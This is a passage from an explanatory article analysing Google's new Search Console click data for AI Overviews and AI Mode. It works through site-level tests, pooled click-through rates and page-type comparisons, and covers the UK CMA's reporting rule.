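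Google's reports for site owners now count only clicks from the AI feature itself. This makes it less likely that the weekly figure Google gave in July included every click on a page with an AI Overview, even those on organic results, because it would be strange for Google to use a much broader definition for its worldwide total. But Google has not said that it uses the same definition for both.

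It is also unclear whether the weekly figure includes clicks from Discover. In December, Google attributed the weekly clicks to "Search AI features", and in June it had included AI Overviews in Discover among its AI Search features. If the figure includes Discover, some of the clicks came from people who were not searching for anything, and estimates based only on the number of Google searches would miss those clicks.

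The UK rule requires Google to report regularly to the regulator, the CMA, but not to publish a total. The first report is due on 3 January 2027, according to the CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice*. In that report, Google must list the metrics it gives publishers, say how it aggregates them and explain how they help publishers make decisions. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or a version without confidential information.

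The CMA also plans to use click and referral data to judge whether the rule is helping publishers keep their traffic, and it can legally require Google to provide evidence. It could therefore obtain the total number of AI clicks in the UK, which individual site owners cannot work out from their own reports.

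## What the first site-level click figures show

On 5 November 2026, nearly four weeks before Google released any click data, Shepard (2026) published an estimate for one website in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search*. Shepard, who owns the site and writes a newsletter about search marketing, had opted it out of Google's AI features for 28 days and calculated that those features had been supplying about 21% of its clicks from Google. Southern reported the test on 9 November.

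### The opt-out test

Switching the AI links off and on again let Shepard see how far the site's total clicks fell without them. The site had been getting 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day, about 10% of its Search impressions. These impressions dropped to zero within an hour of the opt-out and came back almost as fast when the site opted in again. In one search Shepard gave as an example, the site lost three links in the AI answer but kept first place in the organic results.

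From the change in total clicks, Shepard estimated that the site's AI links had a click-through rate of about 0.9%, with a reasonable range of 0.7% to 1.1%. The site's overall rate in Search was about 0.4%. Since AI features supplied a tenth of the impressions, their share of clicks would be:

10% × 0.9 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 22.5%

This is close to Shepard's 21%, given how rounded the inputs are. The two ends of the range give about 18% and 28%.

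The site's ordinary listings also seemed to get more clicks while it appeared in AI answers. Shepard put this lift at about 2.3% and found it strongest on the pages most visible in AI features. Shepard thinks this is probably because people trust a website more when they see it twice in the same results. With the lift included, AI features contributed 23% of clicks. Shepard called the data "pretty compelling", while Southern described only "a possible lift".

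Southern's caution seems right, because the site is small. At a rate of 0.9%, its AI links would have brought in about five to nine clicks a day, out of perhaps 20 to 40 from Google. If the total was 30, about 24 clicks a day came from ordinary listings, or roughly 670 over the four-week test. A 2.3% lift is then about 15 extra clicks, but a total of 670 would typically vary by about 26 through chance alone. The AI links themselves brought in about 175 clicks, which is far too many to be due to chance.

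Search Console also showed the AI clicks and the lift only as one combined drop, which Shepard separated using statistical analysis. Some readers who would have clicked an AI link probably clicked the organic result once the AI link was gone, which would make the test underestimate the AI clicks. For example, if AI links brought eight clicks a day and two of those readers switched to the organic result, the total would fall by only six.

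Wilson-Beales also says that the AI clicks in Search Console are the traffic "exposed" if a publisher opts out, but that the actual loss could be smaller because some of those readers would arrive through ordinary results instead.

### How far one site's result applies

Other changes during the test, such as a shift in the site's rankings or in what people were searching for, could have affected its traffic. Google also redesigned its AI links in October, possibly during the weeks Shepard compared. If opting out reduced clicks, they should recover after the site opts back in, which makes a steady decline easier to rule out. But the test covered only one site, with no other site for comparison.

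A better test will be possible once Google lets publishers withhold individual pages, which the UK rule requires by 3 March 2027. A bakery could then withhold a randomly chosen half of its recipes. Seasonal changes and most changes to Google's rankings would affect both halves about equally.

Shepard warned readers not to assume that the numbers apply to other sites, and acknowledged having done "a fair bit" of work to get the site into AI answers. The 21% depends heavily on how often the site appears in AI features. If those features had supplied 2% of its impressions instead of 10%, with the same click-through rates, they would have supplied less than 5% of its clicks.

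Shepard may now be able to check the estimated clicks against Google's own count for the weeks around the test, if the reports go back far enough. On the day Google released the click data, Wilson-Beales compared two earlier periods, so the reports evidently go back before December.

### Google's statement about half of sites

On 1 December, Google said that 50% of the sites with daily AI impressions had a higher click-through rate in AI features than in Search overall. The other half had the same rate or a lower one, so the two rates were roughly equal for the site in the middle. The figure does not show how large the differences were on either side.

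Every site counts once in this comparison, whether it has ten AI impressions a day or ten million. The rates of very small sites are also unreliable. A site with ten AI impressions a day has 280 in four weeks, and two clicks give it a rate of 0.7%. One more click would raise that to 1.1%, and one fewer would lower it to 0.4%. Many small sites could cross the line between November and December without any change in how readers behave.

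Google includes AI data in the overall performance report, so the statement compares a part with a whole that contains it. Shepard's estimates show what this does. If AI links made up 10% of impressions at a rate of 0.9%, and the overall rate was 0.4%, the rate on the remaining 90% was:

(0.4 − 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.34%

The click rate for AI features was about 2.6 times the rate elsewhere in Search and 2.25 times the overall rate. Comparing AI features with Search overall makes the gap look smaller but does not change which rate is higher, as long as each impression belongs either to an AI feature or to the ordinary results.

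A site can appear in both an AI feature and the organic results for the same search. Suppose this happens in 100 searches and people click each link three times, so each link has a click rate of 3%. If Google counts each search as one impression in the site's overall total, the overall rate is 6%. The AI features would then look half as good as Search overall, even though the two links did equally well.

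The comparison is also biased in Google's favour, because AI Overviews reduce clicks on the results below them and so lower the overall rate that Google uses as its baseline. Suppose a site used to get 20 clicks from 1,000 searches, and AI Overviews halve the clicks on its organic listing to 10. The Overviews also link to the site in 200 of those searches, and people click those links four times. The site's AI rate is 2%, while its overall rate is 1.4%, or slightly less if Google counts the AI impressions separately. Google could include this site in the successful half even though its clicks have fallen from 20 to 14.

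### Pooled rates and individual sites

On 2 December, Schwartz (2026) published one of the first collections of the new data in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*. It covered about ten sites, which together had 165 million AI impressions and about 250,000 clicks, a pooled click-through rate (total clicks divided by total impressions) of 0.15%.

The individual sites had rates from 0.09% to 4.74%, a difference of about 53 times. Three of them were above 3.5%, and five of the ten in Schwartz's breakdown were below 1%. Almost none of this variety is visible in the pooled rate, because a single site had 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks. Its own rate can be worked out from those shares:

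- Impressions: 92.8% of 165 million is about 153 million.
- Clicks: 68.5% of 250,000 is about 171,000.
- Click-through rate: 171,000 ÷ 153 million ≈ 0.11%.

The other sites together had about 79,000 clicks from 12 million impressions, or 0.66%. Leaving out one site therefore more than quadruples the pooled rate.

Even 0.66% is lower than the rates of some of the remaining sites, because it still gives the larger ones more weight. A simple average gives each site equal weight. The three highest rates were 4.74%, 4.23% and 3.58%, and the other seven were all at least 0.09%, so the simple average was at least 1.3%, almost nine times the pooled rate for the same ten sites.

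Google's statement and a very low pooled rate can therefore both be true. Suppose five of the ten sites, all small, had a higher click-through rate in AI features than in Search overall, while the largest site and four others had a lower one. Google's 50% would be exactly right for the sample. The pooled rate would still be 0.15%, because the largest site is only one of the ten sites Google's figure counts but has 93% of the impressions used to calculate the pooled rate.

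The pooled rate is the better guide to how often people click AI links in general, if the sample resembles the web. The share of sites is more useful to an owner who wonders whether a low AI rate is unusual. An owner can't use either figure to predict the rate for a single site, such as a bakery's, because rates on Schwartz's sites differed by a factor of 53.

Schwartz's own site, Search Engine Roundtable, is in the half of sites that fit Google's description. Its AI click-through rate was 0.7%, compared with 0.4% in its main Search report over the same period, which Schwartz called "really bad". Many similar sites also had a higher rate for AI, but at others the AI rate was far lower than the overall rate. Schwartz thinks the result depends on the search and on whether the AI answer leaves the reader with a reason to click.

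A Search Engine Journal check of ten sites was less favourable to Google. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reported on 1 December that AI Overviews and AI Mode together had less than half the click-through rate of web search across those sites. This does not contradict Google's statement either. If the check pooled the sites' clicks and impressions, one or two large sites could have produced the result, as in Schwartz's sample.

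### Publishers, small businesses and polls

Wilson-Beales, who advises publishers, tested Google's statement site by site. On most of the sites, the AI click-through rate was lower than the rate in Search overall. The sites were not a fair sample of the web, so Wilson-Beales did not conclude that Google was wrong.

A small sample can easily be lopsided by chance. Even if exactly half of all sites have a lower AI rate, ten sites picked at random will include seven or more of them about 17% of the time. Wilson-Beales's sites were also not picked at random. Most were publishers, and an AI answer can often replace a news story or an explainer more completely than it can replace a shop.

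Sanchez (2026), in *Search Console AI Clicks*, reported on 6 December that most of a marketing agency's small-business clients had a higher click rate in AI features than in regular search, the opposite of the pattern for publishers. Someone who asks for a good plumber nearby still has to contact one after reading the answer, which could explain the difference. But the agency sells search marketing, so it has a reason to present AI features as an opportunity. Small businesses also have the fewest impressions, which makes their rates the least reliable.

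Schwartz also polled readers on X and LinkedIn. The split was close to even, with slightly more readers reporting a higher rate in the main report than in the AI report. Of the early evidence, the polls come closest to repeating Google's comparison, because each answer describes one site. But readers chose whether to respond, and site owners disappointed with their AI clicks may have been more likely to do so.

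In Wilson-Beales's data, AI impressions in Search rose on every site between the two periods, while the click-through rate fell on most. The number of clicks could still have risen if impressions grew fast enough. On the typical site, AI features supplied what Wilson-Beales called "a noticeable minority" of web clicks from Search. That description fits Shepard's 21% but would also fit a much lower share.

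The gap was wider in Discover. For most of the publishers' sites, its AI features supplied a large share of the impressions but a much smaller share of the clicks, and one site got almost no AI traffic from Discover. People might be satisfied with the AI summary, or Google might be showing summaries for stories that few people would have opened anyway. Wilson-Beales noted that the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

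Two things could inflate the publishers' AI click-through rates in Search. If the AI report includes Top Stories links, some of the AI clicks are really clicks on familiar news headlines. Recent articles also had higher AI click-through rates than older ones on the two sites where Wilson-Beales compared them. But recent articles had higher rates in Search overall too, so the difference may reflect how people read news and have little to do with AI.

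### How page types can reverse the comparison

The largest early sample came from Siege Media, a marketing agency. In *Google AI CTR Benchmarks*, Mankle (2026) analysed Search Console data from 143 sites by industry and page type. *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages* (Southern, 2026) reported findings on 7 December, apparently from the same study. For whole sites, the click-through rate was lower in AI features than in regular results. But when the same pages were compared, the AI rate was higher for every page type except homepages.

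Both results can be true because ordinary search and AI features show different pages. People who type a company's name into Google usually want its homepage and click it very often. People who ask a question are more likely to see a link to an article. The invented figures below are for a bakery with a homepage and a collection of recipes.

| | Ordinary results | AI features |
|---|---|---|
| Homepage | 300 clicks from 1,000 impressions (30%) | 20 clicks from 200 impressions (10%) |
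| Recipes | 90 clicks from 9,000 impressions (1%) | 147 clicks from 9,800 impressions (1.5%) |
| Whole site | 390 clicks from 10,000 impressions (3.9%) | 167 clicks from 10,000 impressions (1.7%) |

The recipes have a higher click rate in AI features than in ordinary results, but the site as a whole has a much lower one. Most of the difference comes from the homepage, which gets 10% of the impressions in ordinary results and only 2% in AI features. Even if people clicked the homepage 30% of the time in both places, the site's click rate in AI features would rise only to 2.1%, still far below the 3.9% in ordinary results.

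This may also partly explain why the small samples disagree. A well-known brand gets many searches for its name, which raise its overall rate and make its AI rate look poor by comparison. A site that few people search for by name, such as a small blog, has a lower overall rate, so its AI rate looks better. Two sites with equally good AI links could therefore fall into different halves of Google's statement.

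The comparison by page type is better for deciding whether an AI link to a recipe is worth having, because it removes the effect of the homepage. It still compares links shown in different positions and for different searches. A recipe may appear in an AI answer to a narrow question about scones, and ninth among the ordinary results for "baking". The AI link might do better because few people click the ninth result, or because the recipe suited the question. An AI Overview above the ordinary result may also have reduced its clicks.

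The whole-site rate could mislead a bakery owner choosing what to publish next. The owner might see 1.7% against 3.9% and conclude that AI features are a poor way to reach recipe readers, even though AI features have the higher rate for recipes.

### Why the samples do not give a web-wide total

Click figures from ten sites, or even 143, cannot be scaled up to the whole web without knowing how many AI impressions Google shows worldwide. But we can calculate how many impressions 2 billion weekly clicks would require. At Schwartz's pooled rate of 0.15%, it would take about 1.3 trillion a week. Each of Google's roughly 96 billion weekly searches, with or without an AI Overview, would have to show AI links to 14 different sites on average.

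That is not believable. Either people worldwide click AI links much more often than they did in Schwartz's sample, or the weekly figure is too high or counts something else. The first explanation is much more likely, because the 0.15% mostly reflects one very large site. At the other sites' click rate of 0.66%, 2 billion clicks would take about 300 billion impressions, or about three per search. That is still a lot if only some searches show an AI feature, but AI Mode conversations can contain several answers, each with its own links.

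Larger samples will be slow to collect. Wilson-Beales pointed out that the new figures are missing from the Search Console API, which other companies' software uses to collect data. Publishers have to read the figures in Search Console or export them by hand, so the companies that normally combine data from thousands of sites cannot do so automatically. For now, the available samples come from site owners and agencies that choose to share their exports.

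### The clicks that AI features prevent

Wilson-Beales also wrote that the reports "can't show how much traffic AI has displaced". Suppose someone asks how long to bake scones, reads the answer in an AI Overview that links to other websites, and does not click the bakery's recipe, which is the second organic result. The search appears in the bakery's data as an ordinary impression without a click, and it does not appear in the AI report. The owner cannot tell it apart from a search in which the reader chose a different recipe.

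Opting out does not show how many clicks a site loses to AI answers either, because the answers stay on the results page without the site's links. A site can gain clicks from those links and still get fewer clicks overall than it would if Google showed no AI answers.

Site owners cannot isolate the effect of AI Overviews by comparing their total clicks from before and after the launch. Their rankings, competitors and articles have all changed since then, and some of their readers now ask chatbots instead. The field experiment avoided this problem by comparing people with and without AI Overviews during the same weeks, which site owners cannot do.
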